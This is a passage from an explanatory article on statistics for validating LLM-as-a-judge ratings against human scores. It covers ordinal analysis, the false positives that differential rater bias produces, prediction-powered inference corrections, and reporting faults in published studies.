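P and Q are equally good on average, but Q's average score is lower because its best replies can't score above 5, while its bad ones can score far below that. A large enough study would find a difference between P and Q (a false alarm), rank P above R (a reversal) and find no difference between P and S (a miss). Liddell and Kruschke say that averaging several Likert items doesn't solve the problem. They recommend ordered-probit regression, which estimates the hidden scale and resembles the ordered logistic regression in Skewed Score.

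De Winter and Dodou counted false positives only when the two distributions were identical, whereas Liddell and Kruschke also counted them when the hidden means were equal but the spreads differed. Tables that de Winter and Dodou added in 2012 support the more cautious view. In one comparison, 100 scores came from a distribution with mean 3.05 and standard deviation 1.21, and 10 scores came from one with mean 3.00 and standard deviation 1.93. The t-test gave a significant result 19% of the time. De Winter and Dodou count this as power, since the distributions do differ, but a researcher interested in means would call most of these results false alarms. De Winter and Dodou's advice to prefer the ordinary t-test to Welch's version, which allows unequal variances, is therefore unsafe for comparing many model scores with a few human ones.

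Liddell and Kruschke's false alarms are errors only if the aim is to compare hidden means. P's and Q's average scores differ, so a t-test that detects the difference is correct about the scores. The hidden mean also depends on the assumed shape of a distribution that nobody can observe.

### Power and ordinal regression

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, studied how analyses can miss real differences between systems. They fitted ordered-probit regressions to human ratings of machine-written text, then used the results to simulate experiments comparing two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. They analysed the simulated ratings with an ordinal regression and with a linear one that treats scores as ordinary numbers. Both included terms for individual raters and texts.

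The ordinal regression detected the true difference more often than the linear one in every condition, and it did about as well with 50 texts as the linear one did with 100. Its advantage was largest when the ratings were noisy and the difference was small. Howcroft and Rieser conclude that most human evaluations of generated text are too small to detect typical differences between systems.

Howcroft and Rieser's large gain from ordinal regression is hard to reconcile with de Winter and Dodou's simulations, in which Mann-Whitney had little advantage over the t-test. For two independent groups, ordered logistic regression with group as the only predictor is nearly the same test as Mann-Whitney, so the gain must come mostly from something else, perhaps from how the two regressions handle differences between raters. It could also come from false positives. Howcroft and Rieser never simulated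 a difference of zero, so we can't tell from their results whether ordinal regression also rejects too often when there is no difference. They also generated their data from the same kind of regression that performed better.

Their ordinal regression would not necessarily prevent the errors Liddell and Kruschke describe, either. Apart from the terms for raters and texts, it gives hidden quality the same standard deviation for every system. A regression can show that chatbots P and Q are equally good only if it lets the standard deviation differ between systems.

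### False differences at high agreement

Arawjo, whose evalstats package came up in the discussion of paired tests, simulated automated raters with known faults. In most of his simulations the conditions under comparison, such as two chatbots, truly had the same average human score, so every significant difference was a false positive. He varied these faults, among others:

- a constant bias, which shifts the scores in every condition equally
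- a differential bias, which shifts them by different amounts in different conditions
- a preference for some other feature of the response, such as length
- a tendency to compress or stretch the scale by 20%
- random errors, either moderate throughout or small for 90% of items and very large for the rest

The largest bias was 0.30 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on the simulated 1-to-5 scale. He then ran standard tests on the automated scores alone and recorded the false positive rate at each level of agreement with the human scores.

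On Likert data, the false positive rate was highest when quadratic weighted kappa or the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation was about 0.80 to 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only when the coefficient was above 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate kept rising with Pearson's correlation. On binary scores, by contrast, higher kappas meant fewer false positives, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. Exact agreement and AC1 were no safer to rely on for numeric scores.

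Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If an automated rater is $b_1$ points too high for one chatbot and $b_2$ too high for another, its average scores differ by

$$(\mu_1 + b_1) - (\mu_2 + b_2) = (\mu_1 - \mu_2) + (b_1 - b_2),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average human scores. A bias that is the same for both chatbots cancels out, but a bias that differs between them looks exactly like a difference in quality.

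Random errors make this false difference harder to detect. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, each has 200 responses, and the human scores have a variance of 1. An automated rater scores the first chatbot 0.15 points too high and the second 0.15 too low, and adds random errors:

| Variance of the random errors | Quadratic weighted kappa | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 27% |
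| 1 | 0.66 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 82% |

A more precise rater raises kappa and also makes the false difference of 0.3 points easier to detect. The bias itself barely lowers kappa, by about 0.01 at most for the values in the table. Collecting more automated scores makes false positives more likely. With 1,000 responses per chatbot, even the third rater would give a false positive nearly every time.

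The rate falls again near perfect agreement on Likert data, probably because raters give whole numbers. Suppose a response deserves a 4 and the rater's bias is +0.3, so the score before rounding is 4.3 plus a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all scores round back to 4 and the bias almost disappears. If the standard deviation is 0.4, about 31% round up to 5 and only 2% down to 3, so almost the whole bias remains. With scores as varied as Arawjo's, kappa would be about 0.99 in the first case and 0.89 in the second, which fits his results.

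Arawjo's simulations show that a high agreement coefficient can't rule out a differential bias large enough to create a false result. They don't show that better raters are riskier to rely on, because he kept the bias fixed and varied the errors, whereas a rater that agrees better with people may well have smaller biases too. When he removed the bias, the false positive rate stayed near 5% at every level of agreement.

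### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference removes the bias by using human scores for a random sample. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and applied it to several real datasets. In every one, a confidence interval that treated the predictions as true data missed the correct value.

To estimate a chatbot's average human score, the researcher proceeds as follows:

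1. Have the automated rater score all the responses.
2. Draw a random sample of them and have people score it.
3. In that sample, work out how far the automated scores are from the human ones on average.
4. Subtract this bias from the average automated score of the remaining responses.
5. Calculate a standard error that includes the uncertainty about the bias.

Suppose people score 50 of 1,000 responses. The automated scores average 3.9 on the other 950. On the 50 that people scored, the automated scores average 3.8 and the human scores average 3.5, so the estimated bias is 0.3 and the corrected average is 3.6.

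Step 5 distinguishes the method from simply subtracting the estimated bias. If the automated scores have a standard deviation of 1, a researcher who subtracted the bias of 0.3 and treated the 1,000 adjusted scores as human scores would report a margin of error of about 0.06. The true margin is several times larger because the bias was estimated from only 50 responses.

A later version, called PPI++, gives the automated scores a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $x$ for human scores and $y$ for automated ones, the estimate is

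$$\hat\theta = \bar x_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar y_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar y_{\text{labelled}}).$$

The formula starts from the human average and adjusts it for chance differences between the sampled responses and the rest. In the example, the automated rater scores the 50 sampled responses 0.1 points lower than the rest, which suggests they are slightly worse than usual. With a weight of 0.6, the formula raises the human average from 3.5 to 3.56. A constant bias has no effect because it is in both automated averages and cancels out. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, and a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as the human scores alone.

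With $L$ labelled and $U$ unlabelled responses, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \lambda y)}{L} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}{U}.$$

The weight on the automated scores that minimises the variance of the estimate is $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)/[(1 + L/U)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)]$. If human and automated scores both have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.63, the best weight in the example is 0.60. The standard error is then 0.111, compared with 0.141 for the 50 human scores alone. A poor automated rater should get a lower weight. With a weight of 1, automated scores that correlated with the human ones at less than about 0.53 would make the estimate less precise than using the human scores alone.

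To compare two chatbots, the researcher corrects each chatbot's average model score using a sample of human ratings of that chatbot, then tests the difference between the corrected averages. This removes the bias in the model scores separately for each chatbot, so it no longer matters if the bias differs between them.

### How many human labels the scores replace

The gain is easier to judge as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without the automated rater:

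$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \dfrac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}.$$

$N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of responses with human scores, $N$ is the total, and $\rho$ is the correlation between human and automated scores. With 50 labels, 1,000 responses and a squared correlation of 0.4, it is

$$\frac{50}{1 - 0.4 \times 0.95} = \frac{50}{0.62} \approx 81.$$

The automated scores for the other 950 responses are therefore worth about 31 human ones. Adding more of them hardly helps:

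| Squared correlation | Correlation | Effective labels, 1,000 responses | Effective labels, unlimited responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 62 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 81 | 83 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 116 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 208 | 250 |

Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers an automated rater not worth using below 0.2. Sunkavalli's twelve models fall short of the 0.4 target on the Portuguese essays, where their correlations of .47 to .56 square to about .22 to .31. Combining their scores with 50 human labels would give only as much precision as 63 to 71 human labels alone.

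Arawjo also converts the two thresholds into quadratic weighted kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. This conversion can mislead, because a constant bias in the model's scores lowers kappa without affecting prediction-powered inference.

The relevant correlation also depends on the analysis. For a paired comparison, in which two chatbots answer the same questions, it is the correlation across questions between the difference in the chatbots' human scores and the difference in their automated scores. The raw scores of an automated rater that recognises hard questions may correlate well with human scores but be of little use for telling which chatbot answered better.

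### Correcting the Mann-Whitney test

The correction works on averages in which each response contributes its own term, but a response's rank depends on all the other responses. A response that ranks fifth among 50 might rank ninetieth among 1,000, so ranks from the labelled sample can't correct ranks from the full set.

Arawjo's solution is to correct the probability of superiority instead, since it means the same thing in a sample of any size. For two chatbots, the researcher calculates it three times, from the human scores on the labelled responses, from the automated scores on the same responses and from the automated scores on the rest. The corrected value is

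$$\hat\theta = \hat\theta^{\text{human}}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\hat\theta^{\text{auto}}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat\theta^{\text{auto}}_{\text{labelled}}\right).$$

Suppose the automated scores give the first chatbot a probability of 0.64 on the unlabelled responses and 0.62 on the labelled ones, while the human scores give 0.52. With a weight of 0.6, the corrected value is 0.53. The test then compares this value's distance from 0.5 with its standard error. The automated scores alone would have shown a clear lead that the human scores don't show.

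In Arawjo's simulations with randomly chosen labels, the corrected test had an average false positive rate of 4.9%, compared with 15.4% for the ordinary test on automated scores. The corrected test detected a modest real difference (0.3 standard deviations) 38% of the time, while the ordinary test on the human labels alone detected it 17% of the time. On real automated scores, the ordinary test's false positive rate was 64%. This overstates the usual risk because Arawjo had a different language model score each group to make the test as hard as possible, which few researchers would do.

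The corrected test still has the Mann-Whitney test's problem with unequal spread. In a separate check, both versions rejected the null hypothesis up to about twice as often as they should when the human scores varied much more in one group than in the other. A corrected Brunner-Munzel test would be the natural remedy, but Arawjo's nine corrected tests don't include one. They do include Welch's t-test, which seems the better choice when spreads differ and comparing averages is acceptable.

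### Two examples

Arawjo's first example uses synthetic data. A student has built a program that gives feedback on practice job interviews and wants to know whether instructions to write plainly improve the feedback. An automated rater gives a score out of 25 to the feedback on each of 60 interviews, with and without the instructions. Feedback written with the instructions scores 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.15 to 0.98, so the instructions don't seem to help.

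But the rater favours long answers, and the instructions make answers shorter. This length bias cancels nearly all of the simulated true gain of 1.5 points. The student scores 15 of the interviews by hand in both versions and finds an absolute-agreement intraclass correlation of 0.83, which does not reveal the bias. The corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

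Arawjo repeated the simulation 60 times. The corrected estimate averaged 1.46 and the uncorrected one 0.24. The correction changed the conclusion in about 63% of the repetitions. Most of the improvement probably came from the human scores. If the squared correlation between the differences were 0.4, adding the automated scores for the other 45 interviews would raise the effective number of labels only from 15 to 21.

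The second example uses real scores in an invented scenario. Trained raters had scored 860 pieces of writing on four topics by students learning English, and the average scores for the topics were nearly the same (3.06 to 3.15, p = 0.47). Arawjo imagines a researcher who doesn't have these scores and relies on the average score from six language models, checked against human scores for 30 randomly chosen pieces per topic.

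Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.66, or "substantial" agreement. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which extends Mann-Whitney to several groups, finds a significant difference between topics on the model scores (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly after Holm's correction. These differences come entirely from the models, which scored one topic 0.15 points too high on average and another 0.06 too low. The corrected test gives p = 0.31. Biases this small barely affect an agreement coefficient, but with 860 scores they are enough to produce a significant result.

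Arawjo then redrew the 30 pieces per topic 300 times. The median kappa was 0.63, and the corrected Kruskal-Wallis test was significant in 5% of the draws. The researcher would have reported a false finding (a significant overall result and at least one significant pair) in 3.7% of the draws. Using only the 120 human scores gives the same 3.7%, so the human labels protect against false findings and the model scores only add power, here by raising the effective number of labels per topic from 30 to 47. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were similar, so the example shows that a validated rater can produce a false finding, but not how often this happens.

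### Whether to correct every time

Arawjo says that researchers should never run tests on automated scores alone, however high the agreement. This seems right if the conclusion is about how people would score the responses, because researchers need human labels from each condition to detect whether the model's bias differs between conditions. The model's scores need no correction if the conclusion is only about how that particular model scores the responses.

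The correction greatly reduces the apparent precision of the comparison. Suppose each of two chatbots has 1,000 automated scores and 50 human ones, with the same variances and correlation as before. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a difference must be about 0.13 points if the researcher trusts the automated scores, 0.44 with the correction and 0.56 with the human scores alone. With the correction, 50 human labels per chatbot are therefore too few to detect a difference of 0.2 points reliably. The uncorrected test would be better if the automated rater had no differential bias, but establishing that would take many more human labels.

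The correction also requires people to score a random sample. Suppose an automated rater scores long responses half a point too high and short ones correctly, and annotators score only short ones to save time. The estimated bias would be zero. When Arawjo simulated non-random labelling, the corrected tests' false positive rates still averaged 5% to 6%, but in the worst condition the rate was 26% for Mann-Whitney and 59% for the Friedman test, which compares several conditions on the same items. He describes the paired t-test and the signed-rank test as the most robust, which is true on average, but their worst rates were 22% and 18%. With random labels, no test exceeded 12.5%, and with so many simulated conditions, chance alone would produce a maximum of around 10%.

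Researchers also must not use the same labels to improve the rater and to correct it. A prompt adjusted to fit 50 human scores will make smaller errors on those 50 responses than on the rest, so the correction will underestimate the bias or its uncertainty. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures an extreme form of this problem, in which the same 200 labels train the prediction model and correct it. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting, which splits the labels so that no response helps train the model that predicts it, raised this to 94% but made the intervals about 30% wider.

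Even when the labels are random and previously unused, PPI++ can do worse than the human scores alone if the sample is small. It estimates the weight given to the automated scores from the labelled responses, and with 15 to 50 of them this estimate is very noisy. Arawjo moves the weight towards a second estimate, the share of random resamples of the labels in which the automated scores receive a weight of at least 0.5. With 30 labels, the original estimate counts for 60% of the result and this share for 40%. He also widens the interval to allow for uncertainty about the weight. This kept false positives near 5% in his simulations, but slightly reduced power when the rater was very good. His package gives no corrected results with fewer than 15 labels, and he recommends at least 30 per condition.

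Perfect agreement in a small sample can also mislead. If an automated rater matches the annotator on all 30 labelled responses, the method estimates its error rate as zero, but a rater that is wrong 9% of the time would match on all 30 in about one sample in 17. Arawjo suggests adding two invented responses per condition, one that the rater scores a point too high and one that it scores a point too low.

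No correction can make up for poor human scores. If annotators also favour long answers, the corrected result will contain their bias. Arawjo advises using the method only where people agree well with each other.

For some tasks the automated scores aren't worth including. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports that human labels alone gave the most stable results when predictions carried no information. In Arawjo's five sets of real ratings, the correlation between human and automated scores was 0.82 for app reviews and 0.73 for privacy judgments, but only 0.24 for chatbot comparisons, 0.22 for translations and 0.11 for decisions on conference papers. The last three are well below his minimum correlation, though these figures pool several models, some of them small.

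The same can happen within one rubric, so researchers have to make this decision separately for each criterion. In the study of unmet medical need, the rank correlations were 0.85 on mortality and 0.04 on disease modification. If they held in a larger study with 1,000 diseases, 50 expert scores would count as about 159 in a rank test on mortality, but only as 50 in a test on disease modification.

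## How published comparisons are reported

Researchers can choose suitable statistics and still publish too little for a reader to check their conclusion. Three reviews have counted some of these omissions, but none covers comparisons of human and model ratings in general, so individual cases matter too.

### What the reviews counted

Loose reporting of ratings predates automated raters. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences on language generation, 85 of which used a rating scale or a Likert scale. In 68 of the 85, the analysis treated the steps between scores as equal, and only three of the 68 gave a reason. In 64 papers, the authors didn't name the type of scale or named it imprecisely. Averaging may have been harmless in many of these papers, but readers couldn't tell whether the authors had considered the spacing between scores. Mann-Whitney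 was among the most common non-parametric tests, and Amidei and colleagues warn that such tests still require independent samples.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo cites this finding slightly more broadly, as the share of papers that report any statistics. The comparisons are mostly between AI models, and only 17.1% of the papers used an automated rater for any of the scoring. Two reviewers coded a sample of 46 papers, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52 across the questions, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but intervals and tests were clearly uncommon.

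The review closest to the subject is *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, which covers 134 studies published up to February 2026. In 13 of them, agreement between an automated rater and experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. In ten studies, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. The median agreement means little because the tasks differed so much. The lowest agreement came from sorting pairs of biomedical terms into four kinds of relation, and the highest from scoring multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines.

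A single study can also produce very different figures. One reported 0.80 agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. In another, the automated rater's agreement was 0.83 when a match with at least one expert counted, but 0.51 against the majority of experts. Matching at least one expert becomes easier with every expert added. With three experts, a model that matches each of them 45% of the time, independently, will match at least one 83% of the time. A paper that reports "83% agreement with experts" therefore has to specify which experts, and how many of them had to agree with the model.

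### Faults that recur

The experts in the study with the two agreement figures evidently disagreed with each other, and readers need to know by how much. Many papers leave this out, including Gupta and colleagues' validation of Bloom.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine annotators and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 responses from 0 to 100. Pairs of annotators correlated at 0.97 on average, which is unusually high for such a task. The models correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, so noise in the human scores can't explain the models' low correlations.

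Correlation does not measure how far a model's scores sit above or below human scores. In the same study, Llama scored responses 23.0 points too high on average and Qwen 9.5, though the intervals for their correlations overlap heavily and the two models look about equally poor on that measure. Combined with the mean absolute errors (27.7 for Llama and 18.6 for Qwen), these figures imply that scores above the human average account for about 92% of Llama's total absolute error and 76% of Qwen's. Llama was more repeatable than Qwen, giving the same score in all three runs for 97% of responses.

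Tiwari's rubric had five criteria, including correctness and clarity, but the models gave only one overall score, so readers can't tell from the results which criterion the models scored too generously. Pooling groups of responses loses similar detail. In Arawjo's essay example, biases differed by topic, but readers couldn't see this from a single kappa.

Readers can easily miss the unit of analysis when a paper reports thousands of scores. Badawi and colleagues, for example, calculated intraclass correlations from the average scores of nine chatbots, not from the scores of individual replies.

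Researchers also validate models on the same responses they used to improve the prompt, as Sharp and colleagues did with 30 of their 40 diseases. Arawjo observes that tools for building automated raters rarely separate the data used to adjust the rater from the data used to check it, although this separation is standard in machine learning. He counts even informal changes as adjustment, such as rewording the prompt after looking at a few disagreements. He advises randomly selecting the responses for tuning before looking at any of them.

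We don't know how many published findings these practices have distorted. Arawjo lists several papers that reported high agreement and then ran tests on uncorrected model scores. He asked some of their authors for the data, but they couldn't share it for ethical reasons. Corrections remain rare, and his search of a large computing library for "prediction-powered inference" returned ten results.

### IBM Watson and a personality questionnaire

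*Modelling and Analysing Behaviours and Emotions via Complex User Interactions*, a doctoral thesis (Ahmed, 2018), illustrates several faults at once. Ahmed wanted to know whether IBM Watson, a commercial text-analysis service, could measure personality accurately enough for his later experiments. Watson estimated five traits from what people had written. The comparison scores came from self-report questionnaires rather than annotators' ratings, but the statistical problem is the same.

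Of 87 people who completed the questionnaire, Ahmed could match 67 to accounts in a scholarship system, and 43 of those had also submitted a letter for Watson to analyse. Each of the 43 had two scores per trait, one from the questionnaire and one from Watson, but Ahmed analysed them as 86 independent scores, first with t-tests and then with five Mann-Whitney tests. He took the absence of significant differences as confirmation that Watson was accurate.

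The published ranks are enough to recalculate the Mann-Whitney results:

| Trait | Mean difference (Watson minus questionnaire) | Probability of superiority (Watson) | p-value in the thesis | p-value from the ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.093 | 0.62 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Agreeableness | +0.058 | 0.58 | 0.188 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.077 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Neuroticism | +0.039 | 0.56 | 0.344 | 0.34 |
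| Openness | −0.067 | 0.44 | 0.327 | 0.33 |

The 0.89 for conscientiousness is probably a misprint for 0.089, which would make a result close to significance look like near-perfect similarity. The thesis also gives U as 43 for every trait, but 43 is the number of people, and the true values range from about 811 to 1,146. The text describes the t-tests as significant on all five traits, but the p-values in the accompanying table range from 0.07 to 0.33.

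A high p-value isn't evidence of agreement. On extraversion, for example, the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −0.01 to 0.19, so Watson's scores could be as much as 0.8 standard deviations too high. Correcting for five tests wouldn't have helped, because the thesis treated a lack of significance as success and the correction makes significance harder to reach.

The thesis needed a correlation between Watson's scores and the questionnaire's across the 43 people, which this comparison doesn't include. If that correlation was above about 0.2 for extraversion and conscientiousness, a paired t-test would have found a significant bias on those traits. So either Watson's scores were only weakly correlated with the questionnaire's, or they were consistently higher, and neither supports the conclusion that Watson was accurate.

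Ahmed also judged by eye that the two distributions were similar on every trait, but his test for equal variances found a significant difference for neuroticism (p < 0.001). The published degrees of freedom imply that one set of neuroticism scores had a standard deviation about 1.7 times the other's.

### PEDAL and the threshold of 0.1

The Mann-Whitney test suits the design better in Kahveci (2026), in *PEDAL*, which describes a platform for developing and archiving AI prompts for science teaching. Researchers run several versions of a prompt, and a language model scores each output from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as subject precision and actionability. The platform then uses the test to compare versions. Outputs from different versions can form independent samples, and the scores are ordinal. (If researchers run every version on the same inputs, the scores are paired by input and the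 test ignores this.)

The test shows only that a model gave one version higher scores. It can't show how well the model agrees with people, because no person scores anything. Researchers paste the evaluation prompt into an external model themselves, and if they use different models for different versions, a difference in how harshly the models score will look like a difference in quality.

A version is labeled "Lab Preferred" if it has the highest average score and differs from the original version with p < 0.1. Kahveci chose this threshold because samples are usually smaller than 30, and the platform discloses it. A lenient threshold is reasonable for deciding which prompt to try next, when a false positive does little harm. It is harder to defend here because the label also appears in the public archive and in the prompt's citation data.

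Testing more versions also raises the chance of a false positive. If no revision is better than the original, all samples are the same size and the test is two-sided, a single revision gets the label about 5% of the time. This is half the 10% error rate because the revision also needs the higher average. The chance that at least one revision gets the label rises to about 17% with five revisions and about 25% with ten. The published criteria don't correct for this. The platform could at least show how many versions a researcher tried. It already stores each rater's identity and role, so it could also store human scores for a random sample of outputs.

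### A results table

Most of these faults would be visible in a table with one row per criterion. Here is the row for Model B, which scored each of the ten responses one point higher than the annotator did:

| Criterion | Responses | Annotator: mean (SD) | Model: mean (SD) | Mean difference (95% interval) | Model higher / equal / lower | Spearman's correlation (95% interval) | Quadratic weighted kappa (95% interval) | Kappa between annotators |
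|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | 10 | 2.7 (1.1) | 3.7 (1.1) | +1.0 (no usable interval) | 10 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 (no usable interval) | 0.71 (0.60 to 0.82) | Not measured |

The two means and their difference show how the human and model ratings compare in level. The standard deviations compare their spread, Spearman's correlation compares how they order the responses, and quadratic weighted kappa measures their agreement. The counts of higher, equal and lower scores also compare level, but without assuming equal steps between scores, and they show how many ties a sign test would drop. The number of responses counts each response once, however many annotators or model runs scored it. Kappa between annotators is the standard for judging the model's kappa.

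The last cell is empty because the example has one annotator, so a reader can't tell whether 0.71 is better or worse than a second person would manage.

Two intervals are missing because the usual formulas give intervals of zero width when every difference is identical or the order is perfect, and ten responses can't justify that precision. The model scored all ten responses higher, which gives an exact interval of 69% to 100% for the true share of responses it scores higher. The interval for kappa is only rough because it uses a large-sample formula.

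The notes under the table should report how many annotators scored the responses, how the researchers combined those scores, and whether they used any of the responses to develop the prompt. If the paper includes p-values, the notes should also give the name of the test and the total number of tests run, including those for models and prompts that the researchers later dropped. For Model B, that would be one sign test, with p = 0.002. Any claim that the bias is negligible should come with the margin and the reason for it. If the paper draws a conclusion about the whole rubric, a final row can give the results for each response's average across criteria.

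### The evalstats checklist

The table covers the validation itself. When researchers go on to use the model's scores to compare chatbots or groups of people, readers need further information. Arawjo's checklist for such studies, which accompanies his evalstats package, asks authors to report:

1. The exact version of the automated rater, with its prompt and settings.
2. How they chose the responses for human scoring. The choice should be random, and authors should disclose any departure from this.
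3. How they built and validated the automated rater, and how they kept the validation data separate from the study data.
4. How they recruited the annotators and how the annotators worked. With several annotators, this includes human-human agreement and the rule for combining scores.
5. The squared correlation between human and automated scores, separately for each condition and measure, plus any agreement coefficient that is customary in the field.
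6. Which corrected test or interval they used, its result and the effective number of human labels.

The correlation in the fifth item has to fit the planned test. For two groups, it is Pearson's correlation for a t-test and Spearman's for a Mann-Whitney test. With more groups, the calculation is more complicated, but evalstats does it automatically. In the essay example, Spearman's correlation was 0.68, which squares to 0.46, but the appropriate value for comparing the four topics was 0.42.

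The checklist doesn't explicitly include the average difference between human and automated scores, or the number of tests run. Its sixth item partly makes up for the first omission, because prediction-powered inference removes the bias from the final result. But anyone who wants to use the same automated rater elsewhere still needs to know its bias on each criterion, so a study of this kind should also publish the table.
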